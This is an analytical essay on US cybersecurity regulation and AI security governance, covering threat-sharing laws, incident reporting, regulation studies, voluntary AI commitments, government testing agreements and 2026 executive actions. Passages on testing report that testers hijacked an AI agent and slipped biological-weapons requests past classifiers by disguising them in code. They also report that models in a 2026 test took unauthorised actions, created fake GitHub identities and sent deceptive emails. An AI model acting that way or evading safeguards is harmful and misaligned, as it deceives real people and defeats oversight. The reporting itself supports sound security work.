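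Lawyers warned in 2025 that companies would share less without the protections. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* found that the autumn lapse seemed to have had little effect on sharing. The lapse lasted only six weeks, and companies could reasonably expect Congress to restore the law, so the small effect may not mean that the law matters less than its supporters claim. The February renewal applied retroactively to the original expiry date, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026).

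Repeated short renewals may do more harm than one short gap. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) says the renewals make it hard for companies to plan how to share information lawfully. A company building a permanent system for exchanging warnings needs to know that the protection will still exist in two years.

The uncertainty now affects AI security too. In 2026 the Treasury Department created Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse in which companies and agencies work together to find and repair software weaknesses quickly. Trade associations told House leaders in July that the programme would be at risk if the 2015 law lapsed, and that the administration had said so too. Riley's *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law* reports that electric utilities' associations were among the 35 groups that asked for a ten-year renewal in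 November. These groups' members benefit from the legal protection, so their support is not independent evidence that it increases sharing.

### The 2022 law that makes reporting a duty

Voluntary sharing leaves the government unaware of attacks that companies prefer to keep quiet. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 is meant to change this. Under the proposed rule, a company would have to tell CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, about a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had happened. A company that paid a ransom would have 24 hours to report the payment.

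The agency expects the rule to cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors and to cost industry $1.4 billion over 11 years, according to the Congressional Research Service. The rule would not require specific defences. If a company failed to report, the agency could ask it for information and then issue a subpoena. A company that ignored the subpoena could face court action or lose the right to federal contracts.

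Congress combined this pressure with protection for companies that report. Regulators generally may not punish a company using information they learned only from its report, but, as with the E-ISAC, officials can still act on what they discover by other means. The proposed rule would also excuse a company from reporting to CISA if it had already sent similar information to another agency that had an agreement with CISA.

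None of these duties applied yet in late 2026. The agency proposed the rule in April 2024, missed the legal deadline of October 2025, and missed its own target of September 2026. It sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October (Mondaq, *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*). The review was still under way on 10 November, by which time the agency had added more technical detail to its existing incident form (Mascellino 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). The National Law Review expects the rule to take effect in early 2027.

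Information technology is one of the 16 sectors, so the rule would probably apply to large AI developers. A developer that noticed a theft of its model weights would then find it hard to keep the theft from the government. But the duty to report begins only with an incident, so a developer that found a serious weakness before anyone had exploited it would not have to report it.

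## Studies that compare many regulated industries

Electric utilities must follow detailed security standards and water utilities mostly don't. But the two industries also differ in size, money and skill, so nobody can tell from these two alone how much the standards matter. Researchers have tried to find out by comparing more industries, using interviews, documents and surveys.

### Threats and regulation as predictors of success

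The US government has responded to attacks on privately owned infrastructure mainly through partnerships, one for each industry, with varying amounts of regulation. In *An Improvised Patchwork*, Atkins and Lawson (2021) studied why some of these partnerships worked better than others. They read public documents and interviewed more than 40 policymakers and senior managers. Sean Atkins was an Air Force officer who had worked on national cyber policy, and Chappell Lawson had held senior posts at the customs agency and on the National Security Council staff.

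Regulatory pressure and the kind of threat that cyberattacks posed to the companies' own operations best predicted success. Other factors, such as how companies in an industry compete, also mattered. Partnerships went better where the responsible agency had a long history with its industry, knew about cybersecurity and had resources to help companies. TSA had a long history with pipelines, but for a time its pipeline security branch had one person.

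A company that stops earning money when hackers get in has a commercial reason to keep them out, even if no official is watching. Frontier AI developers have that reason to prevent sabotage or ransomware, but less reason to prevent theft, which mostly harms outsiders. If the finding carries over to AI, which Atkins and Lawson did not study, preventing theft would have to rely more on regulatory pressure than preventing a power cut does.

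The study is qualitative, so two researchers judged "success" from interviews and documents. They had no official standard to use because, as MIT Political Science's *Defining Success and Mapping the Road Ahead for Public-Private Partnership* (2021) points out, the government had never clearly stated what its policy for protecting infrastructure was meant to achieve.

### How pressure and trust can both matter

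Atkins and Lawson also concluded that collaboration in every industry needs a high level of trust. Trust often starts with personal relationships and grows as the same people keep dealing with each other. This seems hard to reconcile with their finding about regulatory pressure. A company may hesitate to confide in an agency that can fine it, and the Center on Law and Security's *Cybersecurity Partnerships* (2016) notes that the government's double role as partner and enforcer affects how companies see it.

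The two findings are compatible if pressure affects whether a company's directors pay for a security team and send it to meetings with officials, while trust affects what the team tells those officials. A regulation can require a company to report a confirmed break-in within 72 hours, but it can hardly require an engineer to phone an official about something that merely looks odd.

Regulation can help build trust between officials and company staff because it gives them a reason to meet every year. Whether it does depends on how the officials behave. In the power industry, some utilities stopped talking openly to auditors who hunted for technical violations.

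A year later, Atkins and Lawson (2022) seemed more skeptical of regulation. They argued in *Integration of Effort* that standard regulatory tools are unlikely to produce security, because threats change quickly and because companies and the government each hold part of the information and tools needed to respond. They proposed that the government and the most important companies plan and run their defences together.

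This need not contradict the earlier study, because regulatory pressure can make one industry safer than another and still leave both vulnerable to a capable foreign state. Atkins and Lawson still thought the state had to act, since companies' interests only partly match the government's. Their proposal suits frontier AI in one way, because it depends on working closely with a few companies. But that work would take a lot of specialists' time, and CAISI already has too few specialists for its current tasks.

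### Banking as an example

Financial companies meet nearly all the conditions that Atkins and Lawson associate with success. Hackers can steal money from them directly, and a 2020 survey of 13 industries found that insurance and financial companies suffered the most attacks. They are also heavily regulated. Frank Cilluffo, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, lists five federal bodies and the state regulators that a single bank may answer to, and complains that companies have to focus on procedure at the expense of security.

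Yet these competing companies also built one of the best-known systems for sharing warnings, an information-sharing centre called the FS-ISAC, in the late 1990s. ISACA's *A Collaborative Approach to Cybersecurity*, by a member of the committee that created the FS-ISAC, describes this as "coopetition", or cooperation between rivals where working together benefits them more than competing. A bank loses little by warning a rival about a new attack, and the rival may later return the favour.

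Banks have their own business at risk, regulators who can punish them, and colleagues at other banks whom they trust. Regulators can make a bank maintain its defences, while the information-sharing centre passes on warnings that the rules could not have anticipated. Pressure and trust can work together in this way, but the combination makes banking a poor test of either one. If banks are safer than other companies, the reason could be the regulators, the information sharing, the direct risk to their money, or their ability to pay for good security staff.

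It is also unclear how secure financial firms are. Policymakers often treat finance as a model for other industries, but Atkins and Lawson (2021), in *Cooperation amidst competition*, thought that few people understood how well it had done. They studied public material and interviewed people who had worked closely on the industry's partnership with government, and concluded that considerable gaps remained.

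The Carnegie Endowment's *The National Security Implications of Cyber Attacks Against the Financial Sector* warns that companies with financial interests around the world may come into conflict with the US government, which makes it harder to share sensitive national security information with them. Leading AI developers also sell worldwide, so officials who want to share classified warnings with them should expect the same problem.

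A sharing centre also works only if its members contribute. In *State of ICS/OT Security 2025*, a report for the training organisation SANS, Christopher (2025) surveyed 330 professionals who work on the security of industrial equipment. Only 22 per cent actively contributed information to centres like the FS-ISAC, while 34 per cent mainly read what others sent.

### What RAND found in other industries

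After defining the five security levels in 2024, RAND studied how to get AI companies to reach them. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared American systems for enforcing security standards. They give the number of systems as seven but list eight, which cover chemical plants, the power grid, nuclear reactors, health records, payment cards, cloud services for federal agencies, and two kinds of sensitive information held by government contractors. They chose systems that differ in who runs them, what they protect and whether companies have to take part.

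Security requirements in all of these industries began because someone thought companies would not do enough by themselves, or because the government wanted to protect its secrets held by private companies. The payment card industry wrote its own standard because fraud at one careless company hurt the others. The government created a programme for chemical plants because more than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of a high-risk site. The danger from stolen AI models is closer to the danger from chemical plants than to card fraud.

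Mitch and colleagues concluded that a system needs four elements, and that companies comply less and leave more security gaps when any of them is weak.

| Element | What it requires | What happened where it was weak |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership and capacity | Legal authority, staff and expertise | Staff investigating breaches of health records fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023, to just 60 at one point, while complaints rose |
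| Security requirements | Clear standards that fit the industry | Officials did not update cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants for more than a decade, and some plants found it irrelevant |
| Verification | Audits, reports or tests that reveal failures | Some scanners approved for the payment card standard missed known weaknesses, so insecure companies got certificates |
| Enforcement | Penalties, or benefits that officials can withdraw | Some power companies did not fully follow NERC's standards while these were voluntary |

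Weakness in one element can spread to others. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, had too few staff to keep up with applications. Some agencies grew tired of waiting and used unapproved services, which undermined a sound requirement.

Congress let the law behind the chemical programme expire in 2023, so the federal cybersecurity agency can no longer enforce the programme's standards.

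Neither government nor industry was clearly better at running a system. The standards that power companies helped write left out some practices that a leading standards organisation recommends, while the government's chemical guidance became outdated. Mitch and colleagues therefore decline to name a single best design.

### Four models for AI companies

They offer four designs for AI. In the strictest, Congress would create an institute in the Commerce Department with power over every developer of high-risk models. Developers would submit security plans for approval and report on risks every quarter. Government testers would try to break into their systems. The institute could impose rising penalties and suspend a company's operations.

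Another design would extend FedRAMP to AI. A developer that wanted to sell to federal agencies would need approval based on an independent audit, and would lose that approval if its security declined. The White House budget office could set this up through purchasing policy without a new law.

The third design would leave certification to an industry consortium, which would arrange audits, publish a list of companies that passed and remove those that later failed. In the last design, the government would help companies write standards, share intelligence with them, test their defences and help them vet staff, but there would be no common standard to enforce.

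| Model | Level of security | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | High | High | High |
| Approval for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements. Nobody has tried the four models on AI companies, and Mitch and colleagues say they had too little public data on security performance to draw firm conclusions about which existing systems protect best. They based the ratings mainly on how each model is designed. For example, a law that covers every high-risk developer reaches more companies than a contract does, and a consortium that needs volunteers may set easier standards to attract them.

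The interviews provide only limited support for the ratings. The team interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025, as a new administration was taking office. Some federal experts were reluctant to talk, and few interviewees worked at AI companies at the time. The questions were mostly about which security measures companies found hardest and where the government could help, so the answers are better evidence for the kinds of help in the last model than for the high marks given to the first.

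Those high ratings also depend on a regulator that can do its job. The 2018 water law applied to every utility above a certain size, yet most of the utilities EPA inspected were violating it. If Congress gave a new institute CAISI's budget and the legal powers of a nuclear regulator, the likelihood of compliance might be closer to medium than high. Mitch and colleagues' own account of the health records system supports the same conclusion.

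The low rating for self-regulation is also less certain than it looks, because it averages over companies that want to improve and companies that don't. A developer that already wants to stop state hackers may gain more from classified intelligence and government break-in tests than from a standard it has already passed. Under self-regulation, the companies that don't want to improve would do little. Mitch and colleagues let the choice depend on how dangerous the reader thinks AI is, with strict rules if it could cause a catastrophe and a lighter approach if the risks are more ordinary.

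### The industry's claim that regulation doesn't work

The Internet Security Alliance, a trade group whose board members come from many industries, thinks the evidence so far counts against cybersecurity regulation. *Cyber Regulation Has Been Tried and It Doesn’t Work* relies on a survey of 1,009 companies in 13 industries. Health care has had federal data security rules for decades, but it ranked 11th for losses relative to revenue and last for plans to increase spending. Fewer than half of health care organisations had recovery plans for a cyberattack. Finance ranked only in the middle for losses. The group says in *Some Reasons Why Cyber Regulation Doesn’t Work* that more regulated industries like these score no better on security than less regulated ones such as IT and professional services.

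The survey's overall ranking gives a different result. ESI ThoughtLab's *Driving Cybersecurity Performance* (2020) gave each company a score with three equal parts: the company's self-rating against a widely used federal framework, its record in stopping and containing attacks, and an outside rating based on public data. It classed the top 16 per cent as leaders. Leaders made up 38 per cent of insurers, 29 per cent of financial companies and 20 per cent of health care companies, compared with 12 per cent of technology companies and 4 per cent of professional services firms.

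The Alliance chose narrower measures, and some of them are poor measures of security. A company may plan no increase in spending because it spent heavily last year, and losses depend on how often criminals attack as well as on how good the defences are. But the missing recovery plans are a real failing, and ThoughtLab's 2022 follow-up also found that health care had the highest share of unprepared organisations, at 35 per cent.

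But health care is a weak example of strict regulation. The whole country had as few as 60 investigators, so a hospital could expect to go years without a visit. The sector's poor results show that a rule with little enforcement may achieve little, but they don't show that enforcement fails.

The overall ranking is also an imperfect test. Companies scored themselves on a third of it, and those used to dealing with regulators may be good at describing their own compliance. The ranking covered 777 companies, or about 60 per industry, so a few companies could change an industry's place. The survey spanned 19 countries, and only 37 per cent of the companies were in the Americas, so most of the health care companies may never have been subject to the American rules that the Alliance says failed.

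Companies in the survey that followed the federal framework closely were much more likely to be effective at limiting attacks. Of the 151 companies that led on the framework, 64 (42 per cent) were effective, compared with 156 of the other 626 (about 25 per cent). The 42 per cent figure is often quoted to show that compliance is not security. The gap between the two groups may exist because well-run companies both follow the framework and limit attacks. The framework is also voluntary, so the comparison is better evidence about good practice than about legal pressure.

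The Internet Security Alliance's *A Zero Cost Path to American Cybersecurity* (2025) makes the broader claim that no study has ever documented that cybersecurity regulations improve security. It calls for agencies to remove any rule whose benefits they cannot show to exceed its costs. The evidence is indeed thin, but nobody has shown by that standard that voluntary programmes work either, and the Alliance does not apply the same test to the information-sharing law it wants renewed.

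Its complaint about duplication is stronger. It estimates that overlapping rules use up as much as 40 per cent of companies' security budgets, or about $80 billion a year. The group has an interest in fewer rules, but the Biden administration, which favoured regulation, also made removing the overlaps a priority. Merging six sets of requirements for a bank into one would save money whether or not the requirements make the bank safer.

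The Alliance's president, Larry Clinton, adds that the government can't secure its own computers. A federal review found that 71 of the 96 civilian agencies it examined had cybersecurity programmes at risk or at high risk. This is a good reason to doubt that officials should dictate technical details to companies, but a weaker argument against requiring results and sending outside testers to check them. Clinton himself accepts that regulated industries will need some form of cybersecurity regulation.

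### Similar numbers of attacks, less damage

In Christopher's survey of industrial security, a more direct comparison, regulated sites had about as many incidents as unregulated ones, but about half as many led to financial losses or put safety at risk. If that is right, counting only incidents would make the rules appear to have no effect.

This result is based on few incidents. Twenty-two per cent of the 330 respondents, or about 73 organisations, had an incident. Thirteen per cent of incidents caused financial loss or compromised data, and 8 per cent posed a risk to safety or reliability. If each organisation described one incident, those percentages represent roughly nine and six incidents, so a few different answers could have erased the gap. Christopher also once led federal technical work on the grid's security standards and now teaches a course on them.

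In *Drive Regulations into Response*, Christopher says the benefit comes from companies turning a requirement into something staff use, rather than from the rules themselves. For example, a company that reviews who has access to its systems by filling in a spreadsheet every quarter may pass the same audit as one that knows who should be connected at 2 a.m. and can tell a supplier's engineer from an intruder. This explanation is plausible, but the survey compares regulated sites with unregulated ones, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from companies whose staff use the requirements.

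### Why comparing industries settles so little

Regulators are strictest where they expect the most harm, which can make effective rules look useless. Suppose criminals attack each bank 100 times a year and each furniture maker 10 times, and one attack in ten succeeds against a company with ordinary defences. If a rule halves the share of attacks on banks that succeed, each bank still has five break-ins a year, while each furniture maker has one. Comparing the two industries would suggest that the rule had made things worse. California avoided this problem by choosing workplaces for safety inspections at random, but no government has randomly assigned cybersecurity rules to industries.

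Bias can also make companies look more secure than they are. ESI ThoughtLab gave companies credit when a small share of attempted attacks succeeded. A bank that blocks thousands of crude automated attempts will score well on that measure even if a skilled group gets in every year.

The industries are also too few and too varied. The government recognises 16 sectors of critical infrastructure, and the Mercatus Center's *Critical Risks* points out that it drew them broadly to help agencies share information, not to regulate. The chemical sector includes makers of perfume and car paint, and commercial facilities include casinos and office buildings. An average for such a sector may describe none of its members. With only 16 sectors, researchers can't separate the effects of threat, regulation, wealth, competition and long-standing relationships, especially when an industry such as banking has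 nearly all of them.

Rules can also lead companies to detect more incidents. In Christopher's survey, 72 per cent of organisations with regulated sites had invested in logging, monitoring and detection because of the rules. As with violations on the power grid, better detection can raise the incident count even as security improves. The similar incident rates at regulated and unregulated sites could therefore mean that the rules prevented nothing, or that they prevented some attacks and helped companies detect others. Likewise, an AI developer that searched harder for spies could report its first theft of model weights in the year its security improved.

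## Voluntary commitments and testing agreements with AI companies

Evidence from other industries can only suggest how AI companies would respond to pressure or cooperation. The companies' own record with the US government begins in July 2023, when seven of them made promises to the White House. For the next three years, American officials relied mainly on promises and agreements that companies could break without penalty.

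### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, followed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. Each company made the same eight commitments. Two dealt directly with security: to protect unreleased model weights by strengthening cybersecurity, watching for insider threats and limiting which staff could access them, and to reward outsiders who reported weaknesses. Other commitments covered testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks with governments and one another, and publishing what models could and could not do.

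The July version of the commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so it required nothing for GPT-4. In September, the White House widened the scope to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best. The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

The voluntary commitments gave officials no right to check whether companies kept them, and the White House set up no way to monitor them. A company that broke a commitment risked only embarrassment if the breach was discovered.

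### How the companies scored

University researchers made the first thorough check two years later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They considered only what each of the 16 companies had itself published by the end of 2024, not leaks or news reports, and gave a point only where they found enough evidence. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

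The average score was 53 per cent. The companies did much worse on the three of the 30 questions that dealt with protecting model weights.

| Company | Score on all 30 questions | Points for protecting model weights (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 2 |
| Anthropic | 80% | 2 |
| Google | 77% | 1 |
| Microsoft | 73% | 2 |
| Amazon | 67% | 1 |
| Meta | 67% | 0 |
| IBM | 53% | 0 |
| Nvidia | 50% | 0 |
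| Apple | 13% | 0 |

Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on model weights and none got all three points, for an average of 17 per cent. (Wang and colleagues give 22.9 per cent in one passage, but the individual scores average 17.) Only Anthropic had published evidence of a programme against insider threats.

The scores measure what companies disclose about their security rather than how secure they are, so a company that scored zero may still protect its weights. The companies had not promised to publish their security measures, and they have good reason to keep some of them secret. Some of the low scorers build few models of their own, and Meta was giving away the weights of its main model. But the public had no better evidence of the companies' security, and Wang and colleagues consider this the main flaw in the commitments. They recommend that companies publish a report within six months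 of making such promises, with evidence that outsiders can verify.

The overall average also somewhat overstates how well companies did. They scored highest on labelling AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92 per cent, partly because companies that make no models for generating sound or images got the points automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 84 per cent.

The scores also cannot show that the promises changed the companies' behaviour. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September group 45 per cent, but the researchers suspect that the first group's ordinary practices were already closer to what the White House wanted.

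Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, because they signed agreements that let officials test their models directly.

### What testing agreements let officials see

OpenAI and Anthropic made testing agreements in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI. CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

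Under these agreements, CAISI can test models before and after their public release. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, specialists from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can take place in classified settings, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models not yet released. According to CSET, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, also evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear risks.

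The testing examines what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, which gives officials a much closer look than the White House commitments did. But NIST does not mention inspecting how a company stores its weights, so a developer could submit every model for testing and still have weights that are easy to steal.

If a company withheld a model, CAISI could not fine it or block the release. Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech* points out that officials have not revealed which models they tested or what they changed in the older agreements, so outsiders would struggle even to notice that a model had been withheld. OpenAI, however, has confirmed that it provided GPT-5.5 before launch.

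The prospect of mandatory review may have influenced the companies' decision to sign. A day before the May announcement, news outlets reported that Anthropic's Mythos had led the administration to consider a mandatory review of models before release (Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*). A company that already knew about those discussions had an extra reason to volunteer, though the reports themselves came too late to produce the three agreements, which could not have been negotiated in a day.

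### Weaknesses that testers found

The best evidence that testing improves security comes from the companies. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes how CAISI found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites and software on a customer's behalf. Each weakness looked harmless because of the product's other protections, but CAISI combined them with a method of hijacking the AI agent. This would let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the customer on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. The product was already on the market, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day of the report.

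Britain's AI Security Institute, which also relies on voluntary access, focused on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave it private details of how the safeguards worked, along with versions of the models that would not refuse requests. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, some of which led to fixes.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work before release. Both institutes attacked early versions of the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. They got harmful requests past the classifiers using methods such as disguising the requests in code. One discovery led Anthropic to redesign the system instead of just patching the fault.

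Both companies have an interest in praising an arrangement they chose, but neither gains much by admitting that government testers broke its product. The speed of OpenAI's fix also supports the case for cooperation, since no inspector had to prove a violation first. But outsiders can't tell how many reported weaknesses companies left unfixed, because companies choose which cases to publish.

Testing can also go wrong. In July 2026 the British institute ran cybersecurity tests with internet access enabled and important safeguards disabled. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails to people who maintain software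 there. The institute published the findings, although they reflected badly on its precautions, and began building new network controls.

### Refused access and unpublished findings

At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading AI companies agreed that governments should be able to test their models before release. Five months later, Politico's *Rishi Sunak promised to make AI safe. Big Tech's not playing ball* (2024) reported that most of them had not given the British institute this access. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to do. The government had no power to require it. Access improved later that year, when British and American testers jointly examined an upgraded Claude model before its release, so practical difficulties, as well as reluctance, may have contributed to the early refusals.

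US officials have also kept findings from the public. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Virginia, in an exercise run by NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. They found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. Meta's Llama, for example, would explain how to join terrorist groups if researchers asked in Russian or Gujarati. NIST never published the completed report. People familiar with it told WIRED that officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. The companies whose systems were tested had representatives at the exercise and could learn from the attacks, but other developers with the same weaknesses could not.

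In June 2026, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, ordered CAISI to stop publishing, which had a similar effect on a larger scale. CAISI was expected to continue testing internally (Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*), so a company could still learn about its own weaknesses, but its customers and competitors could not. Secrecy also removes bad publicity, the only penalty available under a voluntary agreement.

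Members of both parties objected. Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross about the reports at the end of June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). In August, Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) asked the commerce secretary why CAISI had also removed documents about its testing agreements. The halt was not total, though. Khanna's letter cites a joint British and American assessment from July, posted on NIST's website, of the Chinese model Kimi K3. The testers found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

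### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump's order of 2 June created a second route for testing, run largely by security agencies. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA share responsibility for it, while the Commerce Department, where CAISI sits, has only a consulting role. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that some officials complained that the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing.

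Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, officials first develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and choose the score above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director then decides whether a particular model qualifies. A developer can ask for that decision while it is still building the model.

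If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. An earlier draft of the order reportedly allowed 90 days. The company and the government choose the partners together, and the partners get the model early so that they can repair their own systems before attackers get a comparable tool. The government must protect the company's secrets during the review. The order does not specify a penalty for developers that decline to participate.

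Some officials had earlier compared their plans to a Food and Drug Administration for AI. The final order, however, states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for new models, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Even so, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the scheme "voluntary in form", and companies deciding whether to join had already seen the export controls on Anthropic and the review of GPT-5.6.

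### A framework without a public text

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. The order had directed them to design it with AI developers, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details when they arrived at the White House on 4 August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The White House decided to show it only to participating companies (Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026)).

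The public therefore knows its contents only from people who were briefed. They say it covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that are among the most capable and pose a risk to national security. A source told Nolan that the framework does not clearly define either condition. Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and officials from several agencies review it. During those 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment that records who uses it, and even the developer's employees have limited access.

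That last condition could also reduce the risk of theft. A company may use a powerful model internally for months before release, and every employee with access gives spies another way to steal it. But the restriction applies only during the review, so it would not protect the model in the months before.

Models with public weights appear to fall outside the framework. That would exclude the Chinese models that most worry US officials, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, though a voluntary American scheme would have had little influence over those companies anyway. Developers of open models in the United States disagree about whether the exclusion helps or hurts them. They avoid a review, but customers may prefer a competitor's model that the government has examined.

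It is uncertain which companies joined. Nolan reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants. But the White House announced no agreements after the meeting (Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026)), and it has published no list of participants. The framework was still secret on 10 September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026)).

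The White House has a reasonable case for hiding the benchmark, since a developer who knew it could train a model to score just below the threshold. The case for hiding the rest of the framework is weaker. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the order classifies the test and the threshold but not the framework. The White House could publish the rest and keep companies' submissions confidential, as TSA did with its rewritten pipeline directive.

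Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable rules, objected that a rulebook known only to technology companies cannot protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Secrecy makes it harder to rule out either the group's fear that companies will escape their duties or Thierer's fear that officials will invent new ones.

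### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed another set of promises. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and stop them from breaking into other systems. An internal team and then an independent auditor would check that these controls worked, and a committee of independent board members would receive the results and make sure the company fixed any problems. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes the signatories as saying that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

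Using outside auditors is an improvement on 2023, when nobody outside the companies had a role in checking their promises. But each company chooses its own auditor, and the accord sets no common method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The auditors also report to the company's board, so government officials may never learn what the auditors find.

The accord had no deadlines at first. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the White House announced some on 3 December after meeting the six companies. By the end of December each company should have an internal team and an outside auditor, and should have announced how it will introduce its controls. Minimum internal standards should be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have held a board committee meeting by then. These dates at least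 give outsiders something to check, such as whether a company has an auditor in January.

### Laws that would replace promises

California has turned some of the earlier promises into legal requirements. The governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing the stricter SB 1047, and it took effect in January 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. These companies must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including how they protect unreleased model weights. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

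The law still lets each company write its own plan, so a developer could promise modest defences, keep that promise and fully comply. The fine is also tiny for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, although a public lawsuit by the state might hurt it more by damaging its reputation.

SB 53 also requires companies to report serious incidents to California's emergency office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. It exempts the reports from public-records requests and protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks. But a theft of model weights counts as a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury. Companies would therefore not have to report the kind of theft that security officials worry about most, in which a spy copies a model and uses it quietly.

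*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three proposals that were pending in Congress in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. They differ in how much else they would require.

| Proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
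| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Puts government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions |

Schiff's bill would create the mandatory approval that the June order disclaims. The SAFE AI Act would do the most to reveal what officials cannot see, because evaluators working inside a company could notice problems that tests of the finished model would miss. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would not start for 18 months, and only one Republican supported it. Trahan argues for her own bill partly on grounds of openness, telling reporters that AI oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

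Any of these laws would give CAISI's successor the authority that CAISI lacks, but none would by itself supply the specialists.

### The antitrust suit

AI companies that agree to slow down together face antitrust risk. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). An agreement between rivals to delay better products can harm customers in the same way as an agreement to raise prices.

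The subscribers will need to show an agreement. Executives can each call for a slowdown, hoping that the others or the government will act, without promising one another anything. But even a weak case can make company lawyers nervous about meetings between competitors. Eleven days after the suit, all four defendants signed the White House accord, which commits them to meet regularly and write safety standards.

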